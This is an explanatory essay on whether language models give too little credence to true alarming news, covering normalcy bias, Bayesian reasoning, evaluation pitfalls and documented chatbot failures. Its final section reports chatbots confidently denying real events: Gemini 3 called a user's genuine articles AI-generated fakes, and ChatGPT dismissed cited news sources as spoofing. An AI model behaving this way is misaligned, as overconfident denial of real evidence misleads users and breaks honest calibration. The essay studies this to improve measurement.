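# Do Language Models Give Too Little Credence to Alarming Claims That Are True?

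## What would it mean for a language model to discount alarming truths?

In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and ChatGPT said it had not happened. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

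Do language models, the programs behind such chatbots, give too little credence to alarming claims that are true? Credence here means the probability that a person or model assigns to a claim. A model's credence is the probability that it states or that its answers imply, and using the word doesn't suggest that the model has an inner life. A claim is alarming if it would mean serious harm or danger were it true, however likely it is. A single wrong answer can't settle the question. ChatGPT might have denied the capture because the news was frightening, because it was improbable, or because the text used to train the model was too old to mention it.

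### Normalcy bias in people

The suspicion that language models discount alarming truths draws on studies of people. Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of disaster. According to *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of fire research by Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), people with this bias read cues as signs of everyday events and underestimate both the likelihood and the consequences of disasters. The review explains that most fire alarms are drills, so an office worker who hears one and stays at the desk is usually right.

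In the Time article *How to Get Out Alive*, the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005) gives the example of Elia Zedeño, who was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center when the first plane struck. Zedeño felt the tower lurch, shouted to ask what was happening, and mostly wanted somebody to shout back that everything was fine.

Accounts like this one depend on memory, and so does most of the research. Of the 19 studies of perceived danger and evacuation that Kinateder and colleagues tabulated, 15 were retrospective, and only one had a comparison group. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argued that the bias is weak while people face an alert and forms afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* offers some support for that view. It describes interviews with 125 survivors of European disasters, who most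 often recalled fear, panic and a sense of high risk. But the interviews took place an average of four years later, so they also depend on memory. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, however, surveyed 710 Tokyo adults online about the pandemic and reported signs of the bias.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief. According to *Can nudges save lives?*, 57.2% of residents of Hiroshima Prefecture had checked their shelters and escape routes by 2018, yet only 0.74% took any evacuation action in that year's heavy rains. Few of the others can have doubted that the rain was real. Kinateder and colleagues cite a survey of hurricane survivors in which 58% had stayed put. Some did not think the storm was a serious threat, but others stayed because they believed their own home was as safe as anywhere else, which is not disbelief in the warning.

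Hesitation is not always a mistake, either. It is sensible to check an unconfirmed report, although the delay can be deadly when water is rising fast. Ripley reports that people who hear a flood or hurricane warning usually check it with four or more sources before deciding what to do. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) found that people mostly consult relatives, friends and neighbours; in one flood, only 9% of households tried to ask an official.

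Optimism bias, the tendency to rate one's own prospects as better than the evidence warrants, often accompanies normalcy bias but is distinct from it. After the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, the sociologist William Donner told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that people are generally in denial that a tornado is going to harm them. Someone who thinks this way may fully believe the siren and still expect the tornado to hit another street. Normalcy bias in the narrow sense affects an earlier judgment, whether there is a tornado at all. A language model is not itself in danger from the tornado, so personal optimism has no direct counterpart in it. It could still overestimate how likely good outcomes are in general, but that is a separate error from rejecting a warning.

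The figure often given in popular accounts, that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, is poorly supported. The article usually cited for it, Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, puts the share at about 70% and names no study for that number. It lists Time among its sources, and Ripley's Time article sorts people in disasters into 10% to 15% who stay calm and act, another 15% or less who become hysterical, and a large majority who do very little. That majority is probably Gizmodo's 70%. But Ripley, borrowing a phrase from the British psychologist John Leach, calls these people "stunned and bewildered". That describes shock, and people in shock may fully believe they are in danger.

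Leach's own 2004 article, *Why people freeze in an emergency*, drew on witness testimony and inquiry reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, so its subjects were already in the middle of an accident. The 80% figure does appear in Leach's "10/80/10 rule", as Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) presents it, but there too it refers to people who are stunned.

It is doubtful that disasters even stun most people. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst interviewed disaster survivors for a 1951 paper. *The emergency reaction questionnaire* (Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues, 2020) summarises his results: about 15% had acted in an organised way, 15% had frozen and 70% had shown some degree of disorganised behaviour. Dynes and Quarantelli point instead to a survey of randomly selected people from a stricken area, at most 14% of whom may have shown the early stages of shock. None of these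 figures measures disbelief, so there is no human percentage to compare a model with.

### What a model has read, and what it can look up

Unlike a person, a language model can be ignorant of an event because its training text stops at a certain date. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which that collection holds little or nothing. The cutoff is not sharp, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before it are thinly covered. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months before the raid. The capture of Maduro was therefore a post-cutoff event, which the model cannot have memorised.

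A model at this first stage, trained only to predict text, is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given in the same genre, whether that is a news agency report or a thriller. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Much of post-training consists of human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A bias could enter at either stage, from patterns in the text or from what raters liked.

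Many chatbots can also search the web and give the results to the model before it answers. Searching is slow and expensive, so automated routing decides which questions need it, as Columbia Journalism Review explains, and the companies do not disclose how. When the routing skips a search that was needed, the model answers a question about this morning's news from training text that may be more than a year old.

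A model can therefore flatly deny an event in two different situations. It may have had trustworthy reports and given them too little weight, or it may have had no reports, only a user's question that assumed the event had happened. Only the first case directly shows a model rejecting good evidence, although in the second its answer can still be far more confident than its evidence justifies.

### Alarming claims and surprising claims

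Shocking news tends to be both dreadful and unexpected, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one quality to the other. Here, a claim is surprising if it was improbable given what the model knew, whether its content is good, bad or neutral. Invented examples can easily have one quality without the other.

| | Surprising | Unsurprising |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming** | An earthquake destroys much of central Berlin. | A typhoon kills dozens of people in the Philippines. |
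| **Not alarming** | One person wins a national lottery twice in a month. | A central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged. |

Suppose a model accepts the claim about the typhoon and rejects the one about the earthquake. Both claims are alarming, but the earthquake is more surprising, so the difference doesn't show that the model discounts alarming claims. A better test compares the earthquake with the lottery winner, provided that the two claims are equally improbable and come from equally good sources. If the model doubts both to the same degree, it is discounting surprising claims whether or not they are alarming.

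A model can also be wrong about what has happened, how likely a further harm is, or how worrying that likelihood is. In a disease outbreak, for example, it may reject a sound report that the outbreak has begun. It may accept the report but put the chance of the disease reaching the capital at 2% when the evidence supports 20%. Or it may correctly say 20% but describe that as nothing much to worry about.

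Research on people makes similar distinctions. Kinateder and colleagues describe a model of emergency decisions in which a person first asks whether a threat is real and then whether it calls for protective action. But their definition of normalcy bias covers both likelihood and consequences, so the term includes errors that take different evidence to establish. A language model that soothes its user while stating the right probability has a fault, possibly a dangerous one, but it has not given the claim too little credence.

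### When doubt is right

How much credence should an alarming report get? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once three numbers are in hand. Let p be the prior, meaning the probability of the event before the report arrived. Let t be the chance that this source would report the event if it had happened, and f the chance that it would report it if it had not. Then

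credence after the report = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the claim is that an invasion has begun, and its prior probability is 1 in 1,000. A careful news outlet would report the invasion 90% of the time if the claim were true and 0.01% of the time if it were false. Out of a million such claims, 1,000 would be true, and the outlet would report 900 of them. It would also report about 100 of the 999,000 false ones. About 900 of every 1,000 reports would therefore be true, so a report should raise credence from 0.1% to about 90%.

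An anonymous post is weaker evidence. Suppose such posts appear for 50% of true events and 1% of false ones. The same million claims would then produce 500 true posts and 9,990 false ones, so credence should rise only to about 5%. A reader who doubts the post is reasoning well, even if the invasion turns out to be real.

David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about miracles has the same structure. Hume held that testimony should establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. In the example, a false report from the careful outlet would be about a tenth as likely as the invasion itself, so the report should be believed. The modern maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is also sound, as long as "extraordinary" means improbable, but it does not justify asking for more evidence merely because a claim is horrible.

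Horror is not a term in the formula, but it can still affect p and f. Many disasters are rare, which lowers p, and people invent and exaggerate frightening things, which raises f. Dirga (2026) reported in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* that many of the viral pictures claimed to show Maduro under arrest after the raid on Caracas were AI-generated. If a picture would circulate just as widely whether or not the event had happened, a model should ignore the picture, but it has no reason to deny the event.

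People who doubt warnings have often been doing a rough version of this calculation. The hazard researcher Michael Lindell told Ripley that most people go through life without a disaster, so "this can't possibly be happening to me" is the most reasonable first reaction. That reaction reflects a low prior. *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods* reports that residents blamed their disbelief partly on earlier false warnings, and a source that has often raised false alarms does have a high f.

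A language model's knowledge cutoff weakens the case for denial in two ways. First, if an event is supposed to have happened after the cutoff, its absence from the training text is no evidence against it, because the text would lack it either way. Second, the prior has to cover the whole time since the cutoff. If an invasion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given month, the chance that one has happened within 16 months is about 1.6%. On that prior, the careful outlet's report should raise credence to about 99%, and even the anonymous post should raise it to about 45%. At 45%, a flat denial is far too strong, and the model should say "I can't tell".

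The alarm discount is the credence a claim loses because it is alarming, beyond what its prior probability and its source justify. In the first example, the outlet's report warranted 90% credence. If a model gives it 60%, the shortfall is 30 points, but alarm may not explain all of it. The model may also give too little weight to the outlet's reports, or too little credence to unexpected claims in general. We can test this by giving the model a pleasant claim with the same prior, from the same outlet. If it answers 60% again, there is no alarm discount. If it answers 80%, alarm accounts for 20 of the 30 points and something else accounts for the other 10.

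A model can also discount an alarming claim when it sets its prior. If the evidence supports a prior of 1 in 1,000 but the model starts from 1 in 100,000, it can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the outlet's report and still arrive at about 8%. If it started that low because invasions are dreadful, the low prior is itself an alarm discount.

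## How can the bias be measured without mistaking sound doubt for error?

If we look for an alarm discount by collecting only disasters that struck after a model's cutoff, the probabilities the model gave them beforehand will nearly always look too low, even if the model made no mistake.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a model reads 1,000 warnings and gives each a 5% chance of coming true, and 50 of them do. The model is perfectly calibrated, because the probability it stated matches the frequency of 50 in 1,000. But someone who examines only the 50 warnings that came true will see that the model gave each a 5% chance, and may well conclude that it underestimated the danger.

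The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, can lead to the same false verdict. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Compare the model with an alarmist that answers 60% to every warning:

| Average Brier score | Always says 5% | Always says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| On the 50 disasters | 0.90 | 0.16 |
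| On the 950 false alarms | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| On all 1,000 warnings | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the disasters alone the alarmist looks far better. On the full set its score is about seven times worse.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this trap its name. The paper simulated a random quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the best possible forecast with a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 higher. Over 10,000 cases, the bad forecast had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the good one. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The trap is worst where events are hard to predict. When the simulated quantity was highly predictable, the good forecast had the lower error even among the extremes.

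Earthquakes are very hard to predict, and seismologists aren't put on trial when no earthquake comes. But after one killed 309 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

The fault lies in the choice of cases, because the Brier score itself is sound. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real probability. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, then

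expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when q equals p. On a set of only disasters, the score is (1 − q)², and the best answer is always 100%. Keeping all the cases but counting disasters more heavily also rewards exaggeration. If each disaster counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 5% does best by saying 50%.

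One remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with the example of grocery sales. If we look only at items that sold no units on a given day, the shop's forecast for each was too high unless it was zero, even if the shop forecasts well. Similarly, the forecast for any disaster that happened was "too low" unless it was 100%. Tichy recommends taking all the cases with the same forecast and checking how they turned out. To measure an alarm discount, we would take every claim to which the model gave about a 5% probability. If 15% of the alarming claims in that group came true and only 5% of the calm ones did, the model underrated the alarming claims.

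The other remedy is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Choosing them afterwards can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A tester in early 2024 could include this question only if the answer was already yes, because nobody could record a no until 2036. It came from a test set in which at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early in this way. Questions about whether a disaster will happen before a distant date are especially prone to this problem, so a retrospective test should use only questions whose answer would be known by now, whether yes or no.

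Even on a fair sample, an average Brier score can hide a model's tendency to underrate alarming claims. A model that gives a disaster a 1% chance when the true chance is 5% has underrated it fivefold, but its expected score worsens by only 0.0016. It worsens by the same amount if the model says 46% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises the first error about 13 times as heavily as the second.

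Calibration also doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but useless. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, is less well calibrated but knows much more. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score together.

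The dilemma also affects tests of whether models believe news that has already broken. In an X post republished on the site Backlist, the AI researcher Gavin Leech proposed a "singularity eval" that would count how often models whose training text is a year old reject the news that users bring up. This would be easy to count and useful, since each rejection is an error that a user would notice. But all the items are true, so a model that believed everything users said would get a perfect score. The test would also need false news items to distinguish good judgment from gullibility.

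### Separating alarm from surprise

No experiment appears to have varied only how alarming a claim is while holding its truth, source and degree of surprise fixed. Such an experiment would start with events from after the model's training cutoff, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the top three stories from one news agency on the first day of each month. The rule would keep the tester from picking stories that chatbots are already known to have denied.

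False claims are harder to find. Newspapers rarely report that something unremarkable failed to happen, as Paleka and colleagues point out, so claims drawn from the news are nearly all true. The tester could use rumours that fact-checkers have refuted, or alter real reports, for example by moving an explosion to a different city. But the wording of altered reports may reveal that they are false. Paleka and colleagues examined forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles, and found that simple programs could answer over 80% of one yes-or-no set correctly by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Running a similar program on the claims first would show whether their wording reveals which ones are true.

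Half the true claims and half the false ones should be alarming, and each alarming claim needs a calm partner with the same prior probability, source and style. "A ferry sinks off Sumatra, drowning 200 people" might go with "Divers off Sumatra find a ferry that vanished 40 years ago", provided that careful forecasters with only pre-cutoff information would give both the same chance. (Some experiments avoid the search for partners by inverting a claim, so that the same event is good in one version and bad in the other.)

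A newspaper may be wrong more often about frightening stories than about pleasant ones, so a model could have good reason to trust an alarming report less than a calm one from the same newspaper. To account for this, the tester can state the same track record for each kind of story, such as that 95 of the outlet's last 100 reports of that kind proved true. If the model still trusts the calm report more, different beliefs about the outlet are a much less plausible explanation.

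People should rate how alarming each claim is before they know whether it came true. Afterwards, they will tend to call a claim alarming because of what followed. For example, reports of an unexplained pneumonia in one Chinese city were a modest news story at the end of 2019, but they look ominous now. If the raters know the outcomes, the alarming group will contain too many warnings that came true, and the forecaster's dilemma returns. Using another language model as the rater is risky too, because a newer model may have been trained on the outcomes and a similar one may share the bias being tested.

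The model should then state its credence in each claim in two separate conversations, once with no evidence and once after reading the report. Comparing the two answers shows whether any discount is in the model's initial credence or in its response to the report. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a report multiplies these odds by t / f, where t is the chance that the source would report a real event and f is the chance that it would report an unreal one. Suppose a calm claim goes from 1% to 60% after the report, while its alarming partner goes from 1% to 30%. The same kind of report has multiplied the odds by about 149 for the calm claim but only about 42 for the alarming one, so this model discounts alarming evidence.

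If the alarming claim had instead started at 0.3% and ended at 31%, the final credence would be almost the same, but the report would have multiplied the odds by 149, just as it did for the calm claim. The whole discount would come from the lower prior. A tester who asked only for the final credence could not tell the two cases apart.

### Discernment and the height of the bar

Users seldom ask a chatbot for a probability. They mention an event, and the chatbot either goes along with it or denies it. Signal detection theory can analyze these yes-or-no answers. It separately measures how well a judge distinguishes true claims from false ones and how readily the judge accepts claims of any kind. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to readers of health news, who may believe a false story either because they are poor at telling true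 from false or because they tend to call things true.

The method needs two rates. H is the hit rate, the share of true claims that the model accepts. F is the share of false claims that it accepts. (Textbooks call F the false-alarm rate, but a false alarm here is an alarming claim that is untrue, so "false acceptance" is clearer.) The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

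d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discernment is d′, and higher is better. The criterion c is the height of the bar that a claim must clear. When c is positive, the model leans towards rejection. Here are invented results for one model:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarming claims** | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| **Calm claims** | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | −0.10 |

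The model distinguishes true claims from false ones almost equally well whether or not they are alarming, but it applies a much stricter threshold for accepting the alarming ones. A tester who used only true claims would see acceptance fall from 85% for claims that aren't alarming to 60% for those that are, and might wrongly conclude that the model is bad at telling whether alarming claims are true.

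Whether the stricter bar is a mistake depends on how many of the alarming claims in circulation are true. If a wrong rejection is as bad as a wrong acceptance, the best criterion is

best c = ln(false claims per true claim) / d′

If there are four false alarming claims for each true one, the best c is 1.39 / 1.90, or 0.73, so the model's c of 0.70 is almost ideal. If half the alarming claims are true, the best c is 0, and 0.70 is a marked bias against them.

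Holding alarming claims to a stricter standard than calm ones can reduce or increase a model's total errors, depending on how many of the alarming claims are true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alarming claims are true. With the stricter standard, the model rejects 80 true claims and accepts 40 false ones, for 120 errors. If it accepted alarming claims at the same rates as calm ones, it would reject only 30 true claims but accept 160 false ones, for 190 errors. If 500 of the 1,000 were true and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter standard would produce 225 errors and the looser one 175.

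The same answers from the same model can reflect either sound doubt or bias, and more testing of the model can't show which. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of how often alarming claims are true where the model's users encounter them. Such an estimate is hard to get, and it would surely differ between a news agency's wire and an anonymous forum.

A psychology experiment shows how misleading it is to treat zero as the unbiased position. Locke and Robinson reanalysed a study in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high tone. The best criterion was −0.4, which favours answering "high". People with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05 and the comparison group averaged −0.13. The anxious group therefore looks less biased than the comparison group when measured from zero, although it was further from the best criterion.

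Rewards also complicate the measurement for language models. If rejecting a real invasion did four times as much harm as accepting an imaginary one, the best c would be 0 even with only one claim in five true. But harm affects what a model should do with a claim, such as whether to tell the user to seek shelter, not how probable the claim is. A strict bar for accepting claims is therefore weaker evidence of low credence than a low stated probability is, and a good test would include both accept-or-reject judgments and stated probabilities.

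A tester can also tell the model what share of the claims is true and see whether the bar moves. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models had to distinguish AI-written texts from human ones after reading that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. For alarming claims, the tester could tell the model that exactly half the claims of each kind are true. That information would remove the justification for a bar of 0.70, so a model that kept its bar there would be ignoring it. The models' yes-or-no answers in the 2026 experiment often depended on which option came first, so the tester should vary the order of "true" and "false".

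Bad News is an online game intended to help players recognise disinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, found that in all but two of the experiments, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling false news from true. A study that tested players only on false headlines would have made the game look effective.

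Developers' instructions can affect a model in a similar way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to models' refusals of unsafe requests. As its title indicates, these instructions changed the models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. A test of alarming claims should therefore keep the instructions the same throughout.

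The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much for true claims as for false ones, which may not be so for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small models answer trivia questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. The slope, which would be 1 if the variation were equal, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

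If news claims behave the same way, d′ can change when only the bar has moved. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a model accepts 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If it lowers its bar until it accepts 20% of false claims, it will accept 77% of true ones, and d′ calculated with the simple formula will fall from 1.90 to 1.58. A tester can avoid this problem by collecting probabilities, plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false ones for every possible bar, and comparing whole curves.

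Sample size also matters. With 100 true and 100 false claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two bars is about 0.32, so a difference of 0.8 would be easy to detect. The margin on the difference in d′ is about 0.63, which is too wide to show that discernment is equal. Narrowing it to 0.2 would take roughly ten times as many claims. These figures also assume that the claims are independent, which would not be true of twenty reports from the same war.

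### Models that already know the answer

All of this assumes that the model hasn't read about the events, and the cutoff dates that developers publish are unreliable. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, but OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Grok-4 gave a cutoff a year earlier than the one its developer, xAI, had declared, and the test supported xAI's date.

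A model may not have a single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers became worse in February 2023 and collapsed in December 2024. It declined to answer 46.8% of the questions between those dates and 95.1% afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues tracked such refusals separately, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions that it could have answered. Tests of alarming news should also track them separately, because a tester who counts "I don't know about that" as disbelief will mistakenly find bias in the models that are most careful not to guess.

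A model's knowledge can also extend past its official cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, and it didn't identify one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later add recent news to the standing instructions.

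Since fresh events are scarce, some researchers have used old ones and told the model to forget them, but this doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training cutoffs and some after, and told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. Models that could comply would have done equally well on both sets, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them. The rest of the gap can't be explained by the older questions being easier, because human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

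A tester also cannot detect the problem by reading a model's written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before answering had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their reasoning under the instruction contained no visible reference to later events.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. Wars and disasters get heavy coverage, so leaked knowledge would probably raise a model's credence in true alarming claims more than in true calm ones, which could hide a real alarm discount.

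Web search can also leak later information. Researchers often restrict a search engine to pages from before a past date to recreate what a forecaster could have known then. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this method on about 390 settled forecasting questions. At least one page contained major information from after the date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

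The leaks took several forms. One question, with a date limit in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article that didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search found a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no.

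On 93 questions with leaked answers, an OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the pages that leaked the most and 0.242 when it read only clean ones. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to find the leaks and make the forecasts is a weakness, but human checkers mostly agreed with the model's ratings.

Date filters can fail even when every page they return is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search engine that uses new knowledge to rank old pages can make a past warning look more obvious than it was. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web saved at the time. For a test of belief in news reports, it is simpler to turn off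 search and paste the same report into every conversation.

### Models that stop in 1913

A more radical way to keep later events out of a model's training data is to train it only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from English writing published between 1700 and 1913, most of it in digitised books from Harvard's library. They excluded later text as far as they could, so the model should have no information about the First World War, the 1918 influenza or the crash of 1929. Researchers can therefore test it on a century of later events, both terrible and not, whose outcomes are undisputed.

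Luo and colleagues measured how surprising the model found 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They gave it a question about what it thought of an event, followed by a description and the year, and recorded the probability it assigned to that text. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits of surprise, and dividing that figure by the text's length makes short and long descriptions comparable. Surprise began to rise for events around 1913 and stayed higher for later ones. Two other historical models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs, while surprise stayed fairly flat for a modern model.

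The formula measures how unexpected a particular wording is, not the probability the model gives the event described. Checking whether reports of wars get higher surprise scores than reports of equally unlikely inventions is therefore not a reliable test for alarm discounts. If a model gave a war a 100% chance of breaking out, and there were 1,000 equally likely ways to report it, each report would still carry about 10 bits of surprise. An unfamiliar name such as "penicillin" adds bits whatever probability the model would give to the drug's existence.

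Writing style also affects how models perform. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern multiple-choice test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A modern account of a battle could therefore surprise a historical model just because of its phrasing. Even with a perfect measure of surprise, alarming events would need to be compared with calm ones.

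The training text isn't completely clean either. Luo and colleagues traced the model's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a later volume that carried an early date because its series had started before 1913. Such leaks were rare. A greater limitation is that the model does poorly even on events from its own era. The better of its two post-trained versions could explain and correctly date only 6.2% of the pre-1913 events in Luo and colleagues' test. Talkie-1930, a larger historical model, managed 34.5% for events before its 1930 cutoff.

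Historical models would be more informative if testers asked them directly what they believe. Testers could show a model a newspaper report in period style and ask whether the event really happened, including false reports and calm ones as well as true, alarming ones. Using Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, they could also give the same report of the 1929 crash to a version with a cutoff before the crash and to one with a cutoff after it.

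## What have chatbots done when told of shocking events newer than their training?

Most of the known cases come from users who stumbled on a failure and published it, and one of the most famous involved the date rather than a shocking event. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told an early copy that the year was 2025. The model's training text ended in 2024, and it replied that Karpathy was trying to trick it. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results as proof. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that Gemini 3 called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

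Karpathy then noticed that Gemini 3's search tool was off. When he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. The headlines included Warren Buffett's last big investment before retirement and a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

Some of the model's caution made sense. A user can paste anything into a conversation but can't easily tamper with search results, so a headline is better evidence when it comes from a search tool. But the model needed hardly any evidence to accept the date. People can only use a model after its training ends, so every conversation with it takes place after its training cutoff. Before Karpathy showed it anything, a model that took this into account would have been almost certain that 2024 was over or nearly over.

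An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, had made the same mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes showing the model a security camera picture and being told that the year was wrong. The user played along, claiming to be from the future, and the model eventually answered that it was April 2024 and that the user was somehow sending information from 2025. The model may only have been playing along too, but a message from the future is vastly less likely than out-of-date training text.

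### The capture of Maduro

A little before 9 am Eastern time on 3 January 2026, hours after the raid on Caracas, journalists asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports the answers. The news was already online by then, as an Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) is timestamped 8:35 that morning.

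ChatGPT 5.1 denied that the raid had happened. It listed, with red crosses, things it said the United States had not done, stated that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise of the question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote that the invasion "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", but then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Gemini 3, which had disputed what year it was less than seven weeks earlier, confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.

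WIRED called the denials "expected behavior", given the models' training cutoffs. Columbia Journalism Review objected that a company that advertises up-to-date search has sold a defective product if the search doesn't start when a user asks a plain question about current events. The results from Claude and Gemini support this objection, because their training text also ended long before the raid and they still found the answer on the web. Alarm also can't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture on Saturday and confirmed it on Monday, since the event was equally alarming on both days.

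Perplexity's failure had a different cause. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a "lower-tier model". The question's frightening wording may have triggered that classification. If a filter reacts to such wording, it will send alarming questions to a weaker model, and users will see alarming truths denied more often even if no model gives a claim less credence for being alarming. But a filter that reacts to improbable claims would also have flagged this question, and Dwyer's explanation doesn't show what triggered the filter.

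ChatGPT was still denying the capture in April. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reprints a long conversation about it, but doesn't state which version of ChatGPT was used or whether it could search. When the blogger named CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR, the Library of Congress and several other sources, ChatGPT replied that the list might come from faulty search results, spoofed pages or vandalism on Wikipedia.

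A typed list of names is weak evidence, so ChatGPT had good reason to ask for more. Earlier in the conversation, it had conceded that it should have said it was unaware of the event and that a recent claim would need checking. But in the same message, it said there was no credible evidence of an arrest.

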